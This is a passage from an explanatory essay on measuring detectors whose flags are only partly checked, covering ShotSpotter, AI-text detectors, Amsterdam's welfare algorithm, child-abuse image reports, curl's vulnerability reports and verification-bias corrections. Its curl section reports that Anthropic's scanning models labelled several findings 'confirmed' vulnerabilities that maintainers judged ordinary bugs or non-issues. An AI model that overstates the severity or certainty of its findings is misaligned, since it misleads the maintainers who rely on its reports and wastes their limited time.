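SoundThinking objects to treating unconfirmed alerts as false. Its *Evaluation of Duke Law Study on Fayetteville's ShotSpotter Installation* argues that a lack of evidence doesn't show that no shots were fired, since revolvers leave no casings and criminals rarely abandon their guns at the scene. Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) add in *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report's Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* that some shooters pick up their casings. Clark is the company's chief executive, and Bratton and Morial are board members. New York's police similarly told the auditors that their figures record only what officers found at the scene, and that later investigation might confirm more shootings.

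The objection is correct. Chicago's 9.1% can't be read as the system's precision, because a lack of evidence doesn't show that an alert was false. But the company's own 97% has the same problem, since it depends on the assumption that an alert was right if nobody complained.

The company makes the same assumption when it argues that the system is needed. It says that about 80% of gunfire goes unreported to 911, and cites Fayetteville, where 752 of 964 alerts, or 78%, came without a 911 call. It counts all 752 as gunfire that police would otherwise have missed. Some may have been false alerts, which would make unreported gunfire look more common than it is.

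Better evidence would have to come from tests in which somebody knows what made each sound. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, accuses SoundThinking of largely ignoring this kind of validation. Chicago may soon be able to do it. The city switched ShotSpotter off in 2024, and in November 2026 more than 72% of voters backed a return to gunshot detection. The mayor first wants a free pilot to test the accuracy of competing systems, according to CBS News' *Chicago City Council seeks to force Mayor Brandon Johnson's hand*. CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reports that SoundThinking will be able to take part. If the city judges the alerts only by what patrols find, it will probably end up with the same dispute. It could learn more by having police fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times and places.

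### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

An organisation that knows how often its reviewers are wrong can adjust for their errors using the *Rogan-Gladen correction*. Rogan and Gladen, two epidemiologists, published the method in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works equally well for estimating how many of a detector's flags are real.

Call the true precision *p*. Suppose reviewers confirm a share *s* of the real flags and, by mistake, a share *e* of the false ones. The share of all flags that they confirm, *q*, is then

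q = sp + e(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − e) / (s − e)

Suppose the reviewers in the running example confirm 90% of real flags and 5% of false ones. They confirm 810 of the 900 real flags and about 500 of the 9,990 false ones, or roughly 1,310 of all 10,890 flags. The organisation would report a precision of 12.0%, although the true figure is 8.3%. Because false flags outnumber real ones by about 11 to 1, about 38% of the confirmed cases would be false, even though the reviewers confirm few of the false flags. The correction gives (0.1202 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which is 8.3%.

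The correction recovers the overall share of flags that are real, but it doesn't show which 500 of the 1,310 confirmed cases are mistakes. It also widens the margin of error. If the organisation reviewed a random 500 flags and confirmed 60, the corrected precision would be about 8%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.4 percentage points, even if it knew the reviewers' error rates exactly.

The organisation usually doesn't know these rates exactly, and a small error in *e* can change the calculated precision a lot. If it believed its reviewers confirmed 2% of false flags instead of 5%, it would calculate a precision of 11.4%. If it believed they confirmed 10%, it would get 2.5%, and at 13% the result would be negative. An error in *s* matters less here, since assuming 80% instead of 90% gives 9.4%. When most flags are false, an organisation should therefore put most of its effort into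 finding out how often reviewers confirm a false one.

With ShotSpotter, the unknown number is *s*, the share of real shootings after which police find some evidence. If police never confirm a false alert, precision is the confirmed share of alerts divided by *s*. Police in Fayetteville confirmed 23.7% of the alerts that came without a 911 call. Under this simplifying assumption, 47% of those alerts were correct if police find evidence after half of all real shootings, and 95% were correct if they find it after a quarter. Most of the argument between the company and its critics is about *s*, which none of the evaluations measured.

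Police confirmed 67.2% of the alerts that came with a 911 call. If all of those alerts were real shootings, and evidence was just as easy to find without a caller, then about 35% of the other alerts were correct. But evidence was probably harder to find without a caller, because many of the alerts without a call involved only a few rounds and nobody could point officers to the spot. The true figure could therefore be well above this rough estimate.

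The correction also fails when reviewers make the same mistakes as the detector. Suppose the organisation tests its reviewers on randomly chosen ordinary cases and finds that they wrongly confirm 5%. False flags are not typical ordinary cases, because the detector picked them out for looking like real ones. If the reviewers wrongly confirm 20% of the false flags, they will confirm 25.8% of all flags, and the correction will give a precision of 24.5%, about three times the true figure. To avoid this error, the organisation would need to test reviewers on flagged cases whose truth is known, which are much harder to find.

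New York's gunshot data could contain this kind of shared error. The police count a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation, and 89 of the 122 confirmed alerts in June 2023 had such a call. A loud firework can trigger an alert and also lead a resident to report a shooting, so a call is weaker confirmation than a shell casing.

### When the date settles the question

Johnston (2026) reports in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* that editors now use software to weed out submissions written by AI, and that some writers say they have been falsely accused as a result. It is often impossible to establish whether AI wrote a disputed text, but for older texts the date is enough. Hardly anyone used a language model to write an article before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so a detector that flags a paper from 2015 is almost certainly wrong.

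This makes the false positive rate unusually easy to measure, because nobody has to judge the texts. A journal could run a detector on 1,000 of its papers from before 2022 and count the flags. Ten flags would mean a false positive rate of about 1%, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 1.8%. A small test can't show that the rate is very low. Even if the detector flagged none of 300 old papers, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

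Old papers contain no AI writing, so testers can't use them to measure recall, the share of AI writing that the detector catches. Testers can generate AI texts for this purpose, but real authors may prompt the software differently or edit the result.

A journal can't tell from its flag rate alone how many of the flags are false. Suppose the detector has a recall of 90% and flags 12% of new submissions. If its false positive rate is still 1%, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an AI-written share of 12.4%, and only about 7% of the flags are false. If the false positive rate on new human writing has risen to 5%, the corrected share is 8.2% and about 38% of the flags are false.

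The rate might have risen for several reasons. People who read a lot of chatbot text may pick up its phrases, and many authors use software to correct their grammar. Developers may also have trained the detector on old papers as examples of human writing, perhaps including the ones in the test. It would then do better on those papers than on new writing.

Even an accurate false positive rate is an average over many writers. The detector may wrongly flag people who have a formulaic style or write in a second language more often than the average author, and the journal's old papers may include few by such writers. An editor with a disputed text therefore needs evidence that the detector didn't use, such as earlier drafts or the document's editing history. The editor also has to decide whether a paper counts as written by AI if its author wrote it and a chatbot polished it.

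## Investigating flagged cases: the work, the cost and the findings

An editor with one disputed manuscript can ask the author for earlier drafts, but an organisation with thousands of flags needs a routine that sets out who looks first, what evidence they collect, who decides and how they record the result. This routine affects how many real cases the organisation finds and whether anyone can later calculate how well the detector performs.

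### From flag to recorded result

Amsterdam tested an algorithm called Smart Check on welfare applications in 2023. *Researchworthiness*, an official description of the system in the Algorithm Register, lists the steps that followed a flag. An employee of the enforcement department first checked whether the application deserved an investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and wrote an opinion. Someone in a different department then decided whether to grant the benefit, and colleagues reviewed the decisions.

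The first check is *triage*, in which staff quickly decide which flags are worth a full investigation and which they can dismiss. This saves time, but staff who spend only a few minutes on each flag will dismiss some real cases.

The investigator then needs evidence that the detector didn't have. Amsterdam's Smart Check scored each welfare application on 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An investigator who only reread those 15 items would probably find the same things suspicious. The city's investigators can also request bank records, call the applicant in for a meeting or visit the home, and any of these might turn up an innocent reason for a second address.

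If a third person makes the decision, nobody rules on their own investigation. That person also needs a way to record that the evidence was inconclusive. Without one, unclear cases end up as "confirmed" or "false" depending on the office's habits.

An appeal lets someone who knows the case well correct the decision. In welfare cases, appeals mostly correct wrongful accusations, because people whom the city wrongly clears have no reason to object. In software security, appeals tend to correct wrongful rejections, because the person who reports a flaw usually wants recognition for it and can appeal if the software's maintainers reject the report.

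The last step is to record the result so that someone can count it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, do this with labels in their public tracker. Every suspected vulnerability starts with the label "assess". After judging it, the maintainers replace the label with a severity or "none", and they will reassess if someone objects convincingly. A description of the system appears alongside *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on the blog of curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. Keeping the first verdict, the evidence and the hours spent also helps in measuring a detector.

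An organisation that counts five flags for the same fault as five successes will overstate what its detector has found. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes running totals of what they find. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of these totals fell in November 2026, mainly because many of the findings Anthropic had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

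### What 900 real cases cost

Suppose each flag in the running example takes 30 minutes to investigate. The 10,890 flags then take 5,445 hours, more than three people's work for a year. That is about six hours for each of the 900 real cases among them, and staff spend 4,995 of the hours on false flags. Checking all one million cases without a detector would take 500,000 hours, or 500 hours per real case.

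Triage can reduce the hours spent on flagged cases. Suppose a five-minute look lets staff dismiss 80% of the false flags, but they also wrongly dismiss 5% of the real cases. Triage takes about 908 hours and leaves 855 real cases and 1,998 false flags, which take another 1,427 hours to investigate. The total drops to about 2,330 hours, but the organisation misses 45 real cases. It saves about 69 hours for each case it misses, which might be well worth it if those cases are small overpayments but unacceptable if they are tumours.

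Staff rarely spend the same time on every flag, however. Suppose a false flag takes 10 minutes to dismiss and a real case takes four hours to document and put right. The total is similar, at 5,265 hours, but staff spend 3,600 of them on real cases. Eliminating the false flags would then cut the work by less than a third, compared with more than 90% if every flag takes half an hour. A detector that found more real cases would add to the work.

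### When staff can check only the highest scores

Few organisations can investigate everything. Card fraud investigators, for example, phone only about the day's riskiest payments. Suppose the organisation in the running example has 550 hours, enough to investigate 1,100 flags. If it picked flags at random, it would find about 91 real cases. If it picked those with the highest scores, and the detector performed as it did at the high threshold in the earlier table, it would find 600, or one for every 55 minutes of work.

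Investigating the highest-scoring flags is the better use of 550 hours. It leaves 9,790 flags uninvestigated, and 300 of them are real. Finding those 300 would take another 4,895 hours, or about 16 hours per real case, so a manager could reasonably decide to stop.

The manager could truthfully report that 55% of the investigated flags were real cases and that the detector flags 90% of real cases. But a reader could not tell from those two figures that the organisation found only 60% of the real cases.

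The cut-off also moves with the workload. Staff who always check the top 1,100 flags will work further down the list in a quiet month and find a smaller share of real cases, though the detector hasn't changed. And if they never investigate a low-scoring flag, they can't learn whether the scores deserve their trust. They could set aside 100 of the 1,100 checks for flags chosen at random from further down the list. In this example, those checks would turn up about three real cases, and staff would give up more than that at the top of the list. But if the 100 checks turned up 15, the organisation would know that its scores were burying real cases. (Even this wouldn't reveal anything about the cases that the detector never flagged.)

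### Software flaws that a test can confirm

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. Software maintainers can check a reported flaw more easily and conclusively than a welfare office or police force can check a flagged case, because the reporter can supply a *reproducer*, a small program or input that should trigger the flaw. The maintainer runs it to see whether the software fails, then repairs the code and runs it again.

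Even so, curl's maintainers have run out of time to check reports. The project began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg said that about six years into the programme, seven experienced maintainers were handling three or four reports a week, and someone usually replied within an hour. Then people began sending in large numbers of worthless AI-written reports, and curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

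The main problem soon shifted from bad reports to the number of reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that from March the reports were mostly very good, although nearly all of them involved AI. The maintainers were confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI reports began, and many of the others described real bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and by late May there was more than one a day.

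After a maintainer confirms a fault, *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) lists several further tasks, which are assessing how serious it is, writing a repair, finding out when the fault entered the code, writing an advisory for users and corresponding with the reporter. A worthless report needs only the first of these steps, so better reports meant more work for curl. This resembles the version of the running example in which real cases take four hours. As of May, curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history. By November it had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone, according to *Actual curl rewrites in rust*.

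*curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced a July break for the maintainers, during which the project would accept no vulnerability reports except from customers with a paid support contract. In October the maintainers began handling the less serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg acknowledged that this would not reduce the work per report, and that it would give attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users had the fix.

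### When is a software flaw confirmed?

A reproducer shows that the software misbehaves, but someone still has to judge whether the misbehaviour endangers anyone. The curl project and the AI tools differ in their assessments of that danger.

In May 2026 the curl project received a scan of its code by Anthropic's model Mythos. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the maintainers agreed that one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

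A larger test came in November. Anthropic runs a service called OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects for flaws, and it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one message. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| curl's verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Vulnerability, low severity** | 5 | 11% |
| **Ordinary bug** | 36 | 80% |
| **Not a bug** | 3 | 7% |
| **Completely wrong** | 1 | 2% |

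The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count as real cases, and 91% if any genuine fault counts. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classed far too many findings as vulnerabilities. The finding marked "completely wrong" had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the weakness it described.

The 11% is also lower partly because curl had raised its standard. The maintainers now reject more flaws that could arise only from unlikely combinations of settings. They can't be too strict, because a person whose report they reject can appeal within the CVE programme, the international scheme that gives vulnerabilities their identification numbers. If the flaw is real, someone else will issue the number. Grading severity also involves some guesswork. *A CVE dispute* (2026) explains that the maintainers judge it from the program alone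 because they don't know how people use curl.

Stenberg considered the 45 findings so trivial that he wondered whether curl should stay in the scheme. But an Anthropic researcher had used the same scanner to find a flaw that curl rated high severity, one of its worst in a long time. A detector that mostly reports trivial bugs may be worth keeping for one such discovery. Volunteers and a small paid staff have to do the work, though, and eleven of the reported bugs were still pending when Stenberg wrote about them.

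Anthropic (2026) gives figures for its whole programme as of 2 November 2026. Six outside security firms check some findings before Anthropic passes them on. They reproduce each fault, judge whether it is real and how serious it is, and write a report for the maintainers. Other findings go to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
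| **Candidates that the models produced** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by an outside firm** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed by the firm** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers after review** | 1,862 |
| **Reported to maintainers without that review** | 3,225 |
| **Acknowledged by maintainers** | 3,635 |
| **Repaired** | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed, but this figure isn't directly comparable with curl's 11%. Anthropic's figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. Curl's maintainers would have got 91% if they had counted every genuine fault.

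The 94% may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates either. Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious, so the firms did not review a random selection. Their results alone show only that the share of all candidates that are real lies between 16%, if none of the unreviewed ones are, and 99%, if all of them are. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* made a similar objection to earlier figures, which showed that contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings 89% of the time. Without knowing the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output, nobody could tell whether the published examples were typical. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen candidates would resolve most of this uncertainty.

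Maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. Anthropic considers repairs a more reliable measure of the programme's impact than the firms' verdicts, but a slow one. The 12% does not measure the precision of the reports, since a real flaw can wait months for someone with time to fix it. Anthropic says that human review is the step that limits how many flaws it can disclose, and that it and the firms have confirmed many more than they have had the capacity to report.

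### Amsterdam's Smart Check

An investigator checking a welfare application has to judge whether a person's account of their income and living arrangements is true, because no test can reproduce an error in an application as it can a software bug. An incorrect application may also be a mistake rather than fraud. The investigation itself can harm applicants by delaying money they need or exposing them to questions about their private lives. According to figures from a city adviser, more than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing.

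The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworkers' first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Its data scientists trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model gave each application a risk score, and applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

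Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, identifies two problems with the training data. The city admitted that its label, "worth investigating", was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases carried that label, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

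The second problem makes the scores hard to interpret. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, that 7% of new applications do, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. By the arithmetic for enriched test sets, a score of 0.56 would then mean about a 9% chance that an application deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set its threshold too low, and a gap like this between score and probability could explain why.

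Before the live pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

How unfair such a model looks depends on which errors one counts. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

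| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Share of the group flagged** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Share of the group wrongly flagged** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Share of the group's flags that were wrong** | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| **Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation** | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were much more likely to face an investigation than Dutch ones, yet flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. Both can be true because the share of applicants labelled "worth investigating" differed between the groups. The percentages imply that it was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others in these data. But the city's own staff assigned the labels, and if they judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of that difference would be their error.

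The city chose to equalise the second row, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its data scientists gave some training cases more weight and others less until the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

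Accounts of that pilot contradict each other. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the algorithm, which would have allowed a direct comparison. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register fits the second account better, since it describes employees checking what the algorithm had already labelled, which isn't independent screening.

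The results are also in dispute. Both journalistic accounts report that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The city's research portal, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and that false positives fell. If the city flagged more people and the share of correct flags barely changed, the number of wrong flags must have risen. So either one version is wrong or the two versions use different baselines. The journalists' version is somewhat more convincing because they obtained detailed results from the city, but the city ran the calculations and could not fully replicate some of its own earlier figures.

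In a clearer test, caseworkers would have screened every application without seeing the algorithm's label. Investigators would then have examined every application flagged by the caseworkers or the algorithm, without knowing which had flagged it. This would have cost more and put more people through an investigation.

The bias returned in the pilot, but in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Some of this may have been chance, because the pilot had so few applications. For example, if there were equal numbers of men and women and the model wrongly flagged 100 people, a split of 55 women and 45 men would be a 22% difference. A split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in three even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women.

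The project ended because of that uncertainty. The pilot's manager said the city could not "definitely" establish that the model didn't discriminate, and wanted about 12 more months of testing. The alderman responsible stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council later agreed. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

Stopping the tests was defensible, because continuing them would have exposed real applicants to an algorithm with no proven benefit. But Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. The city discovered this only because it needed a comparison for the algorithm.

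### Britain's housing benefit reviews

Britain has used an algorithm of this kind on a much larger scale. The Department for Work and Pensions scores housing benefit claims for the risk of fraud or error, and local councils review those with high scores. Official figures that Big Brother Watch obtained and published in 2024 show that about two-thirds of the claims reviewed over three years were correct. Those correct claims came from roughly 200,000 people.

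A precision of about one-third is four times that of the running example, and a review of a claim is not an accusation of fraud. Even so, most of the people who had to produce documents had been receiving the right amount. To judge whether the algorithm was worth using, one would need to know how many wrong claims councils would have found by reviewing the same number at random. If a tenth of all claims were wrong, the algorithm would have made each review more than three times as productive, but if a quarter were wrong, it would have added little.

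### Reports of child abuse images

Many online platforms scan users' files for child sexual abuse images. The software compares each image's digital fingerprint with a database of fingerprints of known abuse images, and some systems also try to recognise new abuse images. American companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports about users abroad to police in their countries.

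Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 of these reports in 2024 and considered 106,353 of them, or 52%, relevant under German criminal law. If each report took half an hour to assess, assessing them all would occupy more than 60 full-time staff for a year, not counting later work such as searching homes and identifying children.

The other 48% includes correct detections, so it is a mistake to treat it as the software's error rate, as opponents of scanning sometimes do. A report can correctly identify an image that a platform or American law prohibits but that isn't a crime under German law. In other cases, police can't establish how old the person in the picture was, so nobody can tell whether the detector was right. Some reports are plainly wrong, such as those flagging an innocent family photograph from the beach, but the 52% figure isn't enough to work out how many.

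Irish police figures for 2020, published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, separate some of these outcomes. Of 4,192 referrals, police confirmed 852 as child abuse material and recorded 471 as false positives. The other 2,869 fell into neither group, so the share of correct referrals was between 20% and 89%, a range almost as wide as the one for New York's gunshot alerts.

People can accept all of these figures and still support scanning. Abused children are often too young to report the abuse, or depend on the person abusing them, so a platform's report may be the only warning police get. More than 100,000 relevant reports in a year is a large number of possible crimes, and a precision of about half is high for something so rare among the billions of images sent. But strangers may also look at lawful and very private pictures of people, and officers who sort irrelevant reports have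 less time for urgent ones.

The order in which police read the reports may matter as much as how many are correct. A fingerprint match with a well-known image is close to certain, but the abuse it shows may have happened decades ago. A new image is harder for software to classify and may show a child who is in danger now. If police started with the detector's highest scores, they could reach that child's case last.

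## What is hidden when only flagged cases are checked

Police who read the highest-scoring reports first still have the others on file, but they have no report of an image that the software never flagged. Most organisations know just as little about the cases their detectors miss. In the running example, staff who investigated every flag would have the same records whether the detector had missed 100 real cases or 10,000.

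*Verification bias* is the error that arises when the cases people check differ systematically from those they don't. Checking only flagged cases is the extreme form. Recall calculated from those cases alone would be 100% for any detector, because every known real case would be one the detector had flagged.

Checking other cases on a hunch doesn't solve the problem. Suppose staff also check 2,000 unflagged cases that seem suspicious to them. Their instincts are good, and they find 40 of the 100 missed cases.

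| | Real | Not real | Checked | All cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 | 989,110 |

The true recall is 90%, but an analyst who uses only the checked cases will report 900 out of 940, or 95.7%. This assumes that none of the 987,110 unchecked cases, all of them unflagged, were real. A second analyst sees that 2% of the checked unflagged cases were real and applies that rate to all 989,110 unflagged cases. That gives about 19,800 missed cases and a recall of about 4%.

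The false positive rate is also too high when calculated from the checked cases. The detector flagged 9,990 of the 11,950 checked cases that were not real, or 84%, although its true rate is 1%.

### Begg and Greenes's correction

Medical researchers know this problem well, because the reference standard is often an invasive procedure that doctors avoid performing on patients who seem healthy. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Suppose doctors decide whom to verify purely by the test result. The verified patients with a positive test are then typical of everyone who tested positive, and likewise for the negatives. The analyst can take the share of disease in each verified group and apply it to the whole group:

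recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of checked cases in each group that were real.

*Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) applies the method to data from 2,688 patients who had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Only 471 of them had the reference standard test, angiography, which is an x-ray of the arteries that requires a catheter.

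| Scan result | Disease | No disease | Not verified | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Positive** | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| **Negative** | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the verified patients, the scan caught 195 of the 200 with the disease, a recall of 97.5%. Of the verified positives, 45.7% had the disease, which implies about 650 diseased patients among all 1,423 positives. Of the verified negatives, 11.4% had it, which implies about 144 among all 1,265 negatives. The corrected recall is therefore 650 out of 794, or 81.9%, and the corrected false positive rate is 41%, down from 86%. The raw figures overstated the scan's ability to find disease and greatly understated its ability to recognise healthy hearts.

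The 95% confidence interval for the corrected recall is wide, from 68% to 93%, mainly because doctors verified only 44 of the patients with a negative scan. If six of those 44, rather than five, had turned out to have the disease, the estimate would have been 79%.

The correction leaves precision at 45.7%. But *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* points out that precision is reliable only if the test result alone determines who gets verified. If doctors also consider other information about the patient, precision can be wrong too.

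### Weighting the checked cases

*Inverse-probability weighting* gets the same result differently. It weights each checked case by one divided by its chance of being checked. Doctors verified 30% of the patients with positive scans, so each verified patient in that group counts as 3.3 patients. They verified only 3.5% of those with negative scans, so each verified patient there counts as about 29. Horvitz and Thompson described the idea in survey statistics in 1952.

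Weighting makes it easier to account for several factors that affect who gets checked. The analyst uses the test result, age, symptoms and anything else on record to model how likely each patient was to have an angiogram. Arifin and Yusof also describe a "doubly robust" method, which combines that model with a second one predicting who has the disease, and is reliable in large samples if either model is right. Another option, multiple imputation, fills in the unknown outcomes many times with plausible values and averages the results. With 85 rounds of imputation, the scan's recall was estimated at 80.3%.

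All these versions assume that the chance of checking a case depends only on recorded facts, an assumption statisticians call "missing at random". It fails when people choose cases on a hunch. The 4% recall in the running example is what Begg and Greenes's formula gives for the 2,000 suspicious cases, because the analyst has no record of what made them suspicious.

Suppose instead that the staff had followed a recorded fact. Say 4,000 of the unflagged cases had an earlier complaint on file, and staff checked a random half of them. Each of the 40 real cases they found would count as two, for an estimated 80 in that group. Nobody has checked any of the 985,110 cases without a complaint, however, and no weight can make up for that. If staff checked a random tenth of them, they would expect to find two more real cases, each counting as ten, and the estimate would be right:

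900 / (900 + 80 + 20) = 90%

At half an hour per case, though, checking that extra tenth would take about 49,000 hours, nine times as long as investigating all the flags. If they checked only one case in a hundred, about four times in five they would find no missed cases and estimate recall at 92%. If they found one, it would count as 100 missed cases and lower the estimate to 83%.

### When nobody recorded the reason for checking

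If staff relied on something that isn't in the records, the analyst has to make an assumption about how they chose. Zhou's 1993 extension of Begg and Greenes's method requires the analyst to assume how many times more likely staff are to check a case if it is real. In the running example, they checked 40% of the missed cases and 0.2% of the ordinary unflagged ones, a ratio of about 200. An analyst who guessed that ratio correctly would calculate a recall of 90%. A guess of 50 would give 69%, 100 would give 82%, and 400 would give 95%. An analyst confident that the ratio was between 100 and 400 could therefore report a recall of 82% to 95%, which is much more useful than 4% or 95.7%.

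We can't calculate the ratio from the records because they don't include the number of missed cases. Some methods take the ratio from expert opinion or earlier studies. Others fit a single statistical model of the disease, the test and the decision to verify. Arifin and Yusof apply such a model to the heart scans and get a recall of 71.2%, about 11 points lower than with the standard correction.

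The model's lower figure of 71.2% isn't necessarily more accurate than the correction's 81.9%. It implies that doctors sent 47% of the healthy patients with a positive scan for angiography but only 21% of the diseased ones. Doctors might have spared some very sick patients an invasive procedure, but a gap of that size seems unlikely. The model and the correction fit the observed counts equally well, so further analysis of the same table won't show which is closer to the true recall. With no assumption about the unverified patients, recall could be anything from 14% to 99.6%.

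### Outcomes that never come to exist

A hospital could in principle give an unverified patient an angiogram, but if a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have skipped court. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *selective labels* for data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

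Lending has the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that wanted to improve its small loans with machine learning. The company could look up whether a borrower had repaid a loan that an officer approved but the software would have refused. It had no repayment record for applicants whom the officer refused but the software would have approved, because they never received loans.

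How much this matters depends on how often the software would approve people whom the officers refused. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the software would approve 100 whom the officers refused. If all 100 would have defaulted, the software makes 100 more errors than the officers on these applicants, and if all would have repaid, it makes 100 fewer. Repayment data on the other 900 can't narrow that range, but the range would be ten times smaller if the software would approve only ten of the people the officers refused.

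A lender can measure exactly how much the software's advice changes the quality of loan officers' decisions by randomly giving the advice to some officers and not others, according to work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour explains. This trial can't measure exactly how well the software would do alone, but combining the data from both groups of officers gives a narrower range of possible answers than either group's data does separately.

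Lakkaraju and colleagues get around part of the problem by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Suppose courts assign cases roughly at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter one releases 80. The analyst uses the algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 90 by risk and treats the ten riskiest as jailed. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge, so the analyst can compare how many in each group failed to appear. This method, called *contraction*, works because the algorithm is only applied to people who were released, so their outcomes are known. It can't test whether the algorithm would be right to release any of the ten defendants the lenient judge jailed.

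Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, among other methods, to compare an algorithm with judges' bail decisions. In their simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges may also care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as whether the crime would be violent, but Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime. The simulated gains are large enough to justify a trial, but the study didn't test what happens when judges act on the algorithm's advice.

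Comparing decision-makers doesn't help when they all decide the same way. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, there is no record of whether such applicants would have repaid. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes adding such cases to the training data on the assumption that consistent experts are correct. This fills the gap, but the software also learns any mistake the experts share.

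### Heart attacks among untested patients

Selective labels can also make a model rank patients in the wrong order. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports this in software that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome. This syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart and includes heart attacks and unstable angina. Unstable angina often leaves the ECG looking normal.

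The data came from the emergency department of an American hospital. In 2,437 visits, doctors examined the patient's arteries with a catheter, and 796 of these led to a stent or bypass operation within ten days. In another 65,854 visits, the patient had neither a catheter examination nor a stress test. The researchers trained three existing ECG models on the first group to predict who would get a stent or bypass. For the untested patients, they compared the models' scores with major cardiac events in the next 30 days, which followed 12.7% of the visits.

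The models did well on tested patients, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77. On untested patients, their AUROCs were 0.38 to 0.48, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Untested patients with higher scores were somewhat less likely to have a cardiac event.

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, but 50 of them have disease that the ECG can't show. Doctors test 40 of these 50 because of symptoms or blood results, along with 40 healthy patients. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG. Of these, 300 have the disease, and doctors test 900 regardless of anything else.

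| | Disease among tested | Disease among untested |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Normal ECG** | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 920 (1%) |
| **Abnormal ECG** | 270 of 900 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

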